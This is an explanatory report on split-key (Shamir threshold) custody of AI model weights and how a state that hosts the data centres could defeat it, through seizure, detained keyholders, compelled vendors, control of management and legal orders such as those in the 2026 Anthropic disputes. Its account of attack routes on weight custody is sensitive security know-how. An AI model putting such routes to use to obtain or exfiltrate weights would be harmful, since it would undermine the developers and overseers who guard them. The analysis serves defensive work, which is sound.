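# Split-key custody of AI model weights against a state that controls their location

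## What is threshold custody of model weights, and how does splitting a key work?

Threshold custody of model weights is a way of storing a trained AI model so that no single person can unlock it. The developer encrypts the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and divides the decryption key among several keyholders. A minimum number of them must act together to use the key. The mathematics dates from 1979, and journalists and internet engineers already protect other secrets this way.

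Splitting a key works well against a dishonest employee or a thief with one stolen laptop. A government is harder to defend against if the data centres and some of the keyholders are on its territory, as with the developer's home state, because it can seize machines, detain people and give orders to companies at the same time. Splitting the key also doesn't protect weights in use, because a computer normally has to decrypt a model before running it, and anyone who has the decrypted weights doesn't need the key.

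### Weights, encryption and the weight key

The research organisation RAND (2024) describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using a copy costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). Someone who has the weights needs only computers to run them on and the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights.

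Developers therefore encrypt the weights "at rest", meaning while they are stored on a disk and not in use. RAND sets out five levels of security for AI developers, and from the second level upward it asks for stored weights to have encryption of at least 256-bit strength, with the keys in a dedicated key management system. The weight key is the secret key that encrypts and decrypts the stored file. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, far too many for any computer to try. Raiders who take the disks can't use the weights unless they also get the key, which would let them decrypt the weights and then run or copy them.

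The key is much easier to split than the weights because it is far smaller. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, more than 60 billion times the size of its 32-byte key. The standard method of secret sharing produces pieces about as large as the original. Splitting the weights among five keyholders would therefore produce five pieces of 2 terabytes each, and the keyholders would have to bring several of them to one place at every unlocking. Pieces of the key are small enough to fit on a smart card or a slip of paper.

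*Mind the Gap* (Kacsmar, Komlo and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "Extended Mode" for encrypting a large file and splitting only its key. The paper models this mode on the documentation of Sunder, a tool that the Freedom of the Press Foundation built for journalists. Sunder requires it for any secret larger than 1 megabyte. Recovering the secret takes both the encrypted file and enough shares of the key. A home state can already reach the disks that hold the file, so the protection depends entirely on the key, and it covers only the copies that the developer encrypted under that key. RAND warns that thieves can still take the weights of an otherwise well-defended model if less secure copies exist elsewhere.

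### Shamir's scheme

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle that shows why ordinary padlocks are impractical for shared access. Eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. Each group of five needs a separate lock that none of its members can open. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

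If the key is encrypted with a second key, somebody must then guard the second key. A single accident can destroy a key kept in one place, and keeping several copies gives thieves more places to look. Shamir's solution was a threshold scheme, written "t-of-n", which divides a secret into n shares. Any t shares recover the secret, while t − 1 or fewer leave every possible value of it equally likely.

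The scheme relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line, three fix a parabola, and in general t points fix a curve of degree t − 1. The secret is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis, and each share is one other point on the curve.

A 2-of-3 example with small numbers shows how it works. The calculation takes place modulo a prime number, here 17, which means that only the remainder after division by 17 counts. Let the secret be 11. The dealer, the person or program that makes the shares, picks a slope at random from 0 to 16 and happens to get 5. The line is f(x) = 11 + 5x, and the three shares are:

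- f(1) = 16
- f(2) = 21, which leaves 4
- f(3) = 26, which leaves 9

Suppose keyholders 1 and 3 combine their points, (1, 16) and (3, 9). From x = 1 to x = 3, the line changes by 9 − 16 = −7, which is 10 modulo 17. The line changes by 5 for each step in x, so its value at x = 0 is 16 − 5 = 11, which is the secret.

A raider who has only share 1 knows only that the line passes through height 16 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 16. If it were 3, the slope would be 13, and if it were 16, the slope would be 0. Each of the 17 possible secrets goes with exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so the share gives him no reason to prefer any secret, however much computing power he has.

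Keyholders can also recover the secret in a second way, which matters for one of the arrangements described below. When keyholders 1 and 3 take part, the secret always equals 10 times the first share plus 8 times the third, modulo 17. Here that is 160 + 72 = 232, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 17. The multipliers depend only on which keyholders take part, so anyone can work them out in advance without seeing a share.

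A real weight key needs a much larger prime, or a separate small scheme for each byte. Sunder works byte by byte, so each keyholder's share of a 32-byte key would be about 32 bytes.

The choice of t and n depends on what the owner fears. Shamir recommended setting n to 2t − 1, as in 3-of-5 or 5-of-9. In a 3-of-5 scheme, the owner can lose two shares and still recover the key, and a thief who steals two shares learns nothing about it. Shamir also pointed out that an organisation can give senior people more than one share. In his example, the threshold is three and the company president holds three shares, so the president can sign alone. This is convenient for a company, but it means a state would need to detain only the president.

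### Three arrangements that people confuse

Several distinct systems fit the description "the key needs three of five people", but they leave different things for a raider to find.

In the simplest arrangement, the keyholders bring their shares to one machine, which recombines them into the whole key. Shamir described such a device for signing company cheques. Executives insert magnetic cards, and the device builds a temporary copy of the signing key, uses it and then destroys it. Between signatures the device contains no secret, so it needs no protection against inspection. Likewise, a raider who arrives between unlockings of the weights finds only encrypted weights and an ordinary computer. During an unlocking, however, the computer's memory holds the whole weight key and the shares that produced it, and afterwards the computer may still hold anything it failed to erase.

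A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them under fixed rules without revealing them. An HSM with a card quorum keeps the whole weight key inside the module instead of splitting it, and uses the key only when enough keyholders present their cards. The cards are credentials and contain no part of the key, so the threshold is a rule in the module's software. A raider who takes the module therefore has the whole key, although it is still locked inside. If he can defeat the casing, or get the manufacturer to supply software with a different rule, he doesn't need the cards or the people who carry them. The advantage over recombination is that the key never has to enter an ordinary computer's memory.

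Threshold decryption uses the divided key without anyone ever assembling it. Each keyholder applies his own share to the encrypted data and sends back a partial result, and a combiner merges the partial results. In a common type of encryption, someone with the whole secret, which is 11 in the small example above, would unlock a message by raising a certain number c to the power of 11. Instead, keyholder 1 computes c^16 and keyholder 3 computes c^9. The combiner raises these to the powers 10 and 8 and multiplies them, which gives c^232. In a number system whose exponents repeat every 17 steps, c^232 equals c^11, so the message can be unlocked without any machine holding the number 11 or either share leaving its owner.

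Working software for this exists. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) describes a system in which several sites fit a statistical model to their combined data. The fitted coefficients matched an unencrypted calculation to within about two parts in a trillion. Each site in turn adds to a joint public key and keeps its own secret share, so no dealer has to know all the shares at the start. Decryption is n-of-n, meaning it needs a partial result from every site, so one absent site blocks it. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) describes the t-of-n form, in which a lead party and at least t − 1 others each contribute a partial decryption.

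Neither system guards the weights of a large model. This kind of encryption is too slow to be practical for terabytes of data, so a designer would normally encrypt the weights with an ordinary key, the weight key, and then encrypt the weight key with a second key that the keyholders hold in shares. Each unlocking delivers the whole weight key to the machine that will decrypt the weights. A raider with access to that machine gets this model, but the second key stays safe, as do any other models locked under it.

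| Arrangement | Where the key is between unlockings | What a raider finds during an unlocking | What enforces the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombined shares | Nowhere whole; each keyholder has a share | The whole weight key and the gathered shares | Arithmetic, until the shares meet |
| HSM with a card quorum | Whole, inside the module | The module, and whatever it has just decrypted | The module's hardware and software |
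| Threshold decryption | Nowhere whole; each keyholder has a share | The weight key or plaintext weights, but not the shared outer key | Arithmetic throughout |

### Ceremonies and their errors

Shamir's proof covers only the numbers, not the people who create, carry and store them. Security researchers use the word "ceremony" for a protocol together with everything its human participants have to do. Kacsmar and colleagues examined secret sharing as a ceremony and found several points at which a correct scheme can fail.

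The dealer, who splits the key, starts with the whole key and must delete it afterward, along with the random numbers used to make the shares and every share meant for someone else. If any of these remain, an attacker can target the dealer's computer instead of the keyholders. The same danger returns at each recovery, because the person who gathers t shares could keep them, or the key, and never need the other keyholders again. For this reason, Kacsmar and colleagues assume that participants use each share only once. That would be difficult for an AI company that restarts servers or adds new ones if each restart required gathering shares again.

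Delivering the shares is another weak point. Text messages can be read or altered. Meeting in person keeps the shares secret, but everyone must be able to travel, and a state can close a border. Recovery depends on people recognising one another and knowing who still has authority. In one example in *Mind the Gap*, a journalist called Alice leaves her organisation with her share still valid. If she then asks a former colleague for his, the mathematics does not stop the two of them from opening the files. Plain Shamir sharing also does not check whether a share is genuine, but publishing commitments can add this check. Commitments are numbers that let a keyholder test a share without revealing it.

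These findings come from analysis on paper of three schemes, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. Kacsmar and colleagues assumed a strong adversary with a government's money, computers and legal powers. But they left compromised operating systems and hardware out of scope, and they assumed that honest participants do not collude with outsiders and that deletion works. A home state would attack exactly those assumptions. If a jailed keyholder gives up his share, the effect on the scheme is the same as if he had sold it.

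### Refreshing the shares

If shares stay the same for years, a thief has time to collect them one by one. Shamir proposed issuing new shares of the same secret by drawing a new curve with the same starting height. Kacsmar and colleagues describe a convenient way to do this. One participant splits the number zero into shares and sends one to each keyholder, who adds it to their old share, keeps the sum, and erases the old share.

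In the small example, the update line could be h(x) = 3x, which gives updates of 3, 6 and 9. The shares 16, 4 and 9 become 2, 10 and 1, but the secret is still 11. A thief who stole share 1 last year and share 3 this year holds 16 and 1, and combining them gives him 15 instead of 11. To recover the secret, he has to steal two shares between one refresh and the next.

Refreshing also lets the group revoke a keyholder's share. If everyone except a departed employee receives the update, his old share no longer works with the new ones. The group could do the same after a single arrest, provided at least t keyholders are still free and in contact with each other.

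Refreshing the shares does not protect against simultaneous arrests. A state that detains keyholders 1 and 3 on the same morning gets the shares 2 and 1, which belong to the same edition and immediately give the key, 11. Arrests timed to coincide with a refresh may be worse for the owner. In the security model that Kacsmar and colleagues adopt, a participant whom the adversary controls during an update counts as compromised both before and after it. A keyholder who is offline also keeps an old share until he reconnects, and any t old shares that escaped deletion are still enough to reconstruct the key.

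Refreshing the shares also leaves the weight key unchanged, so it does not help if a state has already captured that key. The developer can re-encrypt the weights under a new key, but that protects only copies the state does not yet have.

### How a state can attack, and what counts as holding out

A home state has three main routes to the weights. It can seize machines, which immediately gives it the encrypted file, any hardware security modules (HSMs) on the premises and, if the model is running, perhaps the plaintext in memory. It can detain keyholders and demand their shares, cards or passwords. RAND counts extortion among the ways to steal weights and notes that state actors can jail people and put pressure on their families. Its rough average of expert opinion gives the most capable state operations a better than 80 percent chance of succeeding by extortion. The state can also compel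 vendors, such as HSM makers or data centre operators, to help. Kacsmar and colleagues mention that some countries have proposed laws that would let a government order technology companies to help it get into encrypted devices.

The routes work best in combination, because a state needs both the disks and enough shares to rebuild the key. A state that can reach both has an easier task than a foreign intelligence service, which would have to smuggle terabytes out unnoticed. Several of RAND's defences limit how fast data can leave a building over the network, so they do not slow down an official who takes the disks away under a warrant.

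Whether custody has survived such an attack depends on what the developer was trying to prevent, and three tests need separate answers:

- The state cannot obtain plaintext weights.
- The state cannot run the model.
- The state cannot do either of these quickly or in secret.

A system can pass one test and fail another. RAND proposes a future device, similar to an HSM, that would hold the weights themselves and let people query and fine-tune the model without releasing them. A state that seized a working device and the credentials for it could run the model but would still have no copy of the weights. If the keyholders in a 5-of-7 scheme all live in one country, the state might open it given enough time, but it would have to detain at least five people, and their families, lawyers and employers would probably notice. The scheme therefore fails the tests of plaintext and use, but it might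 pass the test of speed and secrecy, which a developer might value highly if publicity or a court could restrain the government.

### Locking out the owner

Splitting a key also creates a risk that the owner will be locked out, because nobody can recover the key if more than n − t shares are lost, destroyed or confiscated. In a 5-of-7 scheme, a state needs five shares to open the weights but can block access by removing three. In a 3-of-5 scheme, it needs three shares for either. The number needed to open the weights and the number needed to block access always add up to n + 1. For a fixed group of keyholders, raising the threshold by one therefore means that the state needs one more share to open the weights and one fewer to block access. In an n-of-n scheme, the state must obtain every share to open the weights, but can lock the developer out by detaining a single keyholder.

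Shamir considered it useful that a large enough minority could block the others in groups that do not trust each other. But an AI company could lose its model this way. At its highest security level, RAND recommends an "irrecoverable key policy", which provides no backup for retrieving a lost key, and accepts that the data would be permanently lost. Keeping a spare key in a safe would remove that danger, but the state could then get the key by opening the safe, without having to find several people.

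A state may even prefer lockout. Kacsmar and colleagues treat preventing recovery as an adversary's goal in itself. This can easily happen with Shatter Secrets, one of the tools they studied, which lets a traveller encrypt a device before crossing a border and leave the key shares with friends at the destination. Border officials cannot read the device, but they can keep it, and a traveller without a back-up then loses the data.

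### Where the evidence comes from

Few people have published proposals for dividing control of model weights. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike et al., 2018) suggested dividing the model itself among several parties, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists shared model governance as an unsolved problem. RAND's third security level requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy of the weights, and it allows no more than 20 people to make copies. These rules govern who may instruct a computer system. They do not divide the key, and they bind only people who go through that system.

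Most of the evidence on how split keys fare in practice therefore concerns other secrets, such as journalists' archives, signing keys and encrypted phones. The best-known case is the root key of DNSSEC, the system that authenticates internet domain names. According to the textbook chapter *Secret Sharing*, any five of its seven keyholders can reconstruct the key, and an official of ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, explained the arrangement as insurance against disasters striking both coasts of the United States. Because the plan was designed for recovery after a catastrophe, it provides little evidence about keyholders under arrest. The stakes also differ, because operators can replace a stolen signing key but a developer cannot recall copied weights.

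## What can a state do to a company that holds model weights on its territory?

A state can get much of what it wants from an AI developer by giving the company orders, without seizing a disk or detaining a keyholder. The United States government pressured Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in this way twice in 2026. In February, the Pentagon threatened the company to make it accept the Pentagon's terms for using Claude. In June, the company switched off two models for every customer in response to a Commerce Department order. Published accounts describe no demand for keys or seizure of machines in either case.

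Powers over a company differ in what they yield, and therefore in whether a split key gets in the way:

| Power | What the state gets | What a split weight key changes |
|---|---|---|
| Order to supply a service | Use of the model on the state's terms | Nothing, if the company complies and unlocks the model as usual |
| Order to stop | No use of its own, but it denies the model to others | Nothing |
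| Order to hand over property or data | A copy of the weights, perhaps still encrypted | The state also needs the key, or someone to decrypt the copy |
| Control of the company | Whatever management can tell staff to do | Only what keyholders can refuse their own management |
| Physical seizure | Disks, machines and security modules | Stored weights stay encrypted, but running machines may hold plaintext |

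US law matters most, because American companies develop the leading closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer does not publish.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

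On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Hegseth said that if it refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a supplier from sensitive military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide its services without the restrictions.

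Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The same day, AP reported, the Pentagon's chief spokesman repeated the ultimatum but mentioned only the end of the partnership and the designation. Hegseth did not carry out the threat to use the Act, so the later lawsuits did not test how far the Act reaches.

### How far the Defense Production Act reaches

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law passed in 1950, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Three of its seven original titles remain, according to the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, and Title I contains the main power to compel companies. The Act lapses unless Congress renews it, and when Hegseth made his threat, it was due to expire on 30 September 2026.

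According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, agencies routinely use Title I of the Act to issue priority orders, which put the government at the front of the queue for a product that a company already sells. The president can also make a company accept contracts, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he chooses. The allocation power is largely untested, and presidents have barely used it since the Korean War.

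If the government orders Anthropic to supply Claude without the two contractual limits, government lawyers can argue that the product is unchanged because the weights are the same. Anthropic can answer that it sells no such product to anyone. Federal regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought neither argument was certain to win, while Rozenshtein thought the broad wording on allocation arguably favoured the government. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that no government had ever used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service.

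An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq adds that training shapes all of a model's behavior, so removing the safeguards produces a different and less predictable system. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, found that some agencies claim the power to order products a company does not ordinarily make. He thought Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly and had not done so.

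The government could reply that the Act defines "services" to include developing critical technology. It would also have a firmer legal basis than the FBI had when it tried to make Apple help unlock iPhones in 2015 and 2016. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that does not itself authorize the government to compel production, and a magistrate judge in New York denied its request. But if training a model counts as speech, forced retraining could violate the First Amendment, and the Supreme Court has not settled that question.

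Rozenshtein did not discuss an order to surrender the weights themselves, but the same reasoning supports arguments on both sides. The weights already exist, so the government would not be asking for a new product, and the Act defines "materials" broadly enough to include products and technical information about their use. But most developers of closed models sell access to a model, never the file, so they could call the weights an item they do not supply. Title II of the Act also once gave the government a separate power to requisition property, which Congress let lapse in 1953, so a judge might conclude that the power to allocate does not include a power to take. Anthropic would be in a weaker position than most developers because it already supplies copies of Claude to run on government systems.

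These demands have different consequences for custody. A company that must supply answers can keep its stored weights encrypted and its key divided. A company that must retrain the model has to decrypt the weights, but it can do this on its own machines. A company that must surrender plaintext weights loses all the protection the key gave. Officials who know how the weights are stored would ask for the plaintext weights, or for both the encrypted weights and the key.

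### The designation and the lawsuits

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation, barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and declared that the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

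The ban on contractors was a greater threat than the loss of the Pentagon's business. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) compares a Pentagon award worth up to $200 million with the $14 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic reported in February. A company with that revenue can afford to lose one customer, but it would find it much harder to lose every customer and supplier that also works for the military, including the cloud companies whose data centres it uses.

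The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March, the California court temporarily blocked the first designation and Trump's directive. On 27 August, it ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied the company due process. The court struck down the designation and the ban on contractors.

In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and may stop contractors from using it in defence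 work. The ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

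The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic only provides the model, either to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. Once the model is in place, the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or see what users ask it. Anthropic's usage restrictions were purely contractual, and it had no technical means of enforcing them.

Splitting the weight key at Anthropic's headquarters would have made no difference to those copies. A deployed model does not degrade, so a state that has a working copy needs the developer only for the next model. Whether the state can also extract the weights depends on how the machines running the copy protect them.

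The D.C. Circuit's reasoning may also create a legal risk for developers that adopt split keys. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the Pentagon's version of Claude after deployment. The court still found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. By that standard, a developer might also count as a supply-chain risk if its keyholders could refuse, for any reason, to unlock a model that the military relied on.

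### The June order to stop

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to order the company to keep both models from any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic disabled them for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*). It may have gone further than the order required because a company that does not know its customers' nationalities would find it hard to block only foreign nationals. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models.

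The government did not obtain a copy of either model, but for up to 18 days it kept both from their users. A split key offers no defence against this, because it is meant to stop people from unlocking the weights without permission, and here the state wanted the models to stay unused. A split key could even help enforce such an order. In a 5-of-7 scheme, three keyholders who chose to obey could prevent the other four from unlocking the model again after a restart. An order about foreign nationals might also exclude a foreign keyholder, if officials treated unlocking the weights as access to the model.

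Governments may come to use their power to stop a model more routinely. An executive order of 2 June called only for a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described an unpublished framework from the administration as a "de facto" licensing system. Under such a system, officials could hold a model back before its release instead of ordering the company to withdraw it.

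### Taking the files and the machines

US agents ordinarily use a warrant to take data. Under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, a judge who finds probable cause can authorise agents to seize storage media or copy what is on them. A warrant would give them the encrypted weights, and perhaps plaintext from a running machine. But the rule is about crime, so officials who simply want a powerful model would need another legal basis.

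Title VII of the Defense Production Act also lets the president require companies to provide information. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order that made AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. President Trump later revoked the order. Officials can learn from such reports which weights exist and perhaps where they are, which would help them plan a seizure, but the reports do not give them the model.

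China's law imposes a much more general duty. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. The duty applies to the company, its managers and each keyholder. Anthropic might object that the government had ordered a product it does not sell, but a Chinese developer could hardly make that objection. The law does not mention model weights, and agencies rarely disclose how they use it.

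### Taking control of the company

A state that controls a company can use the people who already know how to run it. In April 1952 President Truman had his commerce secretary take possession of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The secretary told the companies' presidents to carry on as operating managers for the United States. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no authority to seize the mills. That decision remains the main legal obstacle to a president seizing an AI company without a law that allows it.

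More recently, the Netherlands took partial control of a technology company. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law, against Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The minister gained the power to block or reverse company decisions, but the state did not take ownership and production could continue. In early October the Amsterdam court that handles company disputes suspended the chief executive and put almost all the shares under an independent administrator. The minister suspended his order in November.

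The Nexperia dispute did not involve model weights, but it shows how quickly control of a company can change when a state and a court act together. Within about a week, different people were entitled to give orders at the Dutch headquarters. The company's Chinese subsidiary then told its staff that they could refuse instructions from the Netherlands, so the change in control was most effective where the Dutch state could enforce it.

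Governments can also influence who runs a company without using formal power. In November 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after he had resigned. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*, drawing on a *Washington Post* report, says defence officials discussed using the Defense Production Act as leverage, and that Trump confirmed he had called into a board meeting to press for Huang's return. A Pentagon official denied the discussions took place, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, and a person familiar with the board's thinking said the board had not felt threatened. Trump's intervention is better established than the threat to use the Act.

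These cases matter for threshold custody because management often chooses the keyholders. Suppose an AI company divides its weight key among seven employees, any five of whom can unlock the model. Instead of coercing five employees, a state can coerce the chief executive, who then tells five of them to approve an unlocking. If the company restarts its servers regularly, those employees may have approved dozens of unlockings before and may not know that this one is for the government.

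A keyholder can refuse to use his share, because dismissing him does not transfer it. But the chief executive can ask the other six, and any five of them can issue new shares that exclude the keyholder who refused. If an administrator can change the list of authorised cards on a hardware security module, management may need fewer than five willing keyholders. The state could also persuade the board to replace a chief executive who resists.

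To protect the weights from its own management, a developer can give some of the shares to outsiders whom management cannot appoint or dismiss. In the 5-of-7 scheme, at least three keyholders must be outsiders, since five insiders could unlock the model alone. But any three keyholders can also block an unlocking, so the outsiders could lock the company out of its own model. Any threshold scheme that prevents insiders from unlocking the model alone also gives the outsiders, acting together, a veto.

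The rule for replacing keyholders needs the same protection. If management can replace an outside keyholder who resigns or becomes unreachable, a state only has to wait for a vacancy or create one. Outside keyholders also protect only the stored weights. They cannot stop a chief executive from telling engineers to copy plaintext weights from a machine that is running the model.

### Courts and delay

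The value of these protections depends partly on whether the state obeys its own courts. Bullock expected a company that received a Defense Production Act order to comply under protest, because refusal can bring criminal penalties, and to immediately seek a temporary restraining order. Rozenshtein notes that courts can sometimes grant one within days.

Complying under protest makes sense for an order to supply a service, which the company can withdraw if it wins, but much less sense for an order to surrender weights. A 2-terabyte file takes less than half an hour to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Even if a judge later orders officials to delete the weights, the developer cannot reliably check that no copy remains. The steel companies got their mills back after about eight weeks, but an AI developer might get back its buildings and its authority over staff while the state kept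 a copy of the model.

A threshold scheme could therefore be useful against a government that respects court rulings, because even a few days' delay could give the company time to get a hearing before anyone copied the weights. The delay may have to be longer, since the California court did not block the measures against Anthropic until 17 days after the company sued. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. In its reasoning, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. Judges who reason this way might let officials take the weights first and rule on the legality afterwards.

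Officials may also get what they want without a ruling. Baker observed that a company can be brought to an agreement simply because a legal power is available, and if a chief executive gives in to a threat, the courts have nothing to review.

If a government ignores its courts, a restraining order does not stop its agents, and the limits of the Defense Production Act no longer protect the company. Delay can still give staff time to alert the public or shut down the machines. The agents can get the weights if they find them in plaintext in the data centre or force enough keyholders to unlock the stored copy.

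## What does a split key protect once the weights are in use?

A threshold scheme controls only the decryption of the weights, and anyone who has them in plaintext can use them without the keyholders. A jailed keyholder who refuses to give up his share protects nothing if the state's agents have already entered a data centre where the weights are decrypted in memory.

Developers can't easily avoid decrypting the weights to run a model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, explains why. To produce an answer, a computer combines the user's input with the weights in a long series of multiplications, so it needs the weights' actual values. Methods for calculating on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider them too immature for large models and conclude that inference (running a trained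 model) requires full decryption. Some hardware, discussed below, is designed to hide the decrypted weights from the people who operate it, but on ordinary servers an administrator can reach them.

A split key protects the weights better when they stay encrypted most of the time and few plaintext copies accumulate.

### From training to serving

A model's weights start as random numbers, which the training program adjusts repeatedly. Each adjustment reads and rewrites the weights, so they are in plaintext in the cluster's memory throughout a run that may last months. The engineers in charge of the run and the administrators of the machines can access them there. A raider would gain little in the first week but would get an almost finished model near the end.

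The program also saves checkpoints, snapshots that let it resume after a hardware fault. A developer can encrypt checkpoints without the keyholders, because public-key encryption requires the private key only to open a file. To resume from an encrypted checkpoint, the program has to read it, which does require the keyholders. Faults are common in large runs, and a company that had to gather five keyholders after each one would leave expensive machines idle. It would be tempted to keep recent checkpoints in plaintext, or under a key that the training system can use by itself. A raider who seized that system would then get a model perhaps a few hours out of date.

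Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups may expose the weights. They also point out that a developer who finishes a model on ordinary machines still has the unencrypted original after deploying an encrypted version. They advise destroying the original, because it might be easier to steal than the protected copy. Destroying it takes some care because storage systems often make copies automatically, and a file that an engineer deletes from one disk may survive on another that only the storage administrators know about.

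When staff evaluate a model before release, researchers who study its internal workings need the weights, while testers who only ask it questions don't. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although she expected them to scale this back. To use a plaintext copy on a laptop, the state needs the laptop and perhaps its password.

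Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, starts from decrypted weights and produces a new set that may be as valuable as the old one. Developers also make compressed versions that store each weight in fewer bits. Using one byte per weight instead of two shrinks the trillion-parameter model from 2 terabytes to 1. The team making each version has access to decrypted weights while it works, and the developer has to encrypt every version it keeps.

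Serving the model to users spreads the unencrypted weights most widely. If each AI chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, one 2-terabyte copy needs at least ten chips. A popular service runs many copies, often in cloud companies' data centres, and both the developer's engineers and the data centre's administrators may be able to access them.

The stored copy that feeds these servers may also have weaker protection than the one at headquarters. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a developer that keeps its encrypted weights in cloud storage and the key in the cloud company's key management service. An intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the service's access policy to give himself permission to decrypt the weights. If the serving system can get the key from such a service, the intruder can bypass the five of seven keyholders that headquarters requires.

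### Three moments of seizure

A split key gives the most protection when the model is archived and the machines are off. State agents who enter the building find an encrypted file and empty memory, and they need a quorum of key holders to decrypt the file. This assumes that the developer has left no plaintext copy on another disk and no security module on site that holds the whole key.

If the agents arrive while the cluster is restarting and the keyholders have not yet approved the unlocking, the state is no better off than with an archived model. Once the keyholders approve, the key goes out to the servers, and the plaintext weights are available as soon as one group of chips has loaded them.

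The protection a split key gives also depends on whether the keyholders take part in restarts. If a service has 1,000 servers and each restarts once a month, there are about 33 restarts a day, and few companies would convene a quorum that often. A more convenient design has the quorum unlock a key service once, and the service then automatically supplies the key to any server that identifies itself correctly. A state that captures this system while the key service is running can restart servers as often as it likes.

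For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that developers consider keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights. The connection can be automatic or manual, but only a manual one gives a keyholder the chance to refuse.

When a cluster is serving users, the state could try to copy the weights or simply use the cluster. To copy them, someone has to log in to the running machines and read the weights out piece by piece, or find a decrypted file that the servers left on a local disk. An engineer who runs the service could probably do either. Agents can't just unplug the machines and take them away, because the chips' memory loses its contents without power. Once the state has a copy, it no longer needs the building, the staff or the key.

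The state needs even less to keep the cluster running, just electricity, cooling and the existing staff, who already know how to operate the service. It can keep the managers in place and have them report to the state, as the US government did with the steel mills in 1952, so officials could be using the model the same day.

Whoever controls the servers would escape most of the developer's restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three protections on the commercial version of Claude: training that shapes the model's behaviour, safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers accept. Someone who controls the servers can switch off the safeguards and ignore the policy, so only the training remains.

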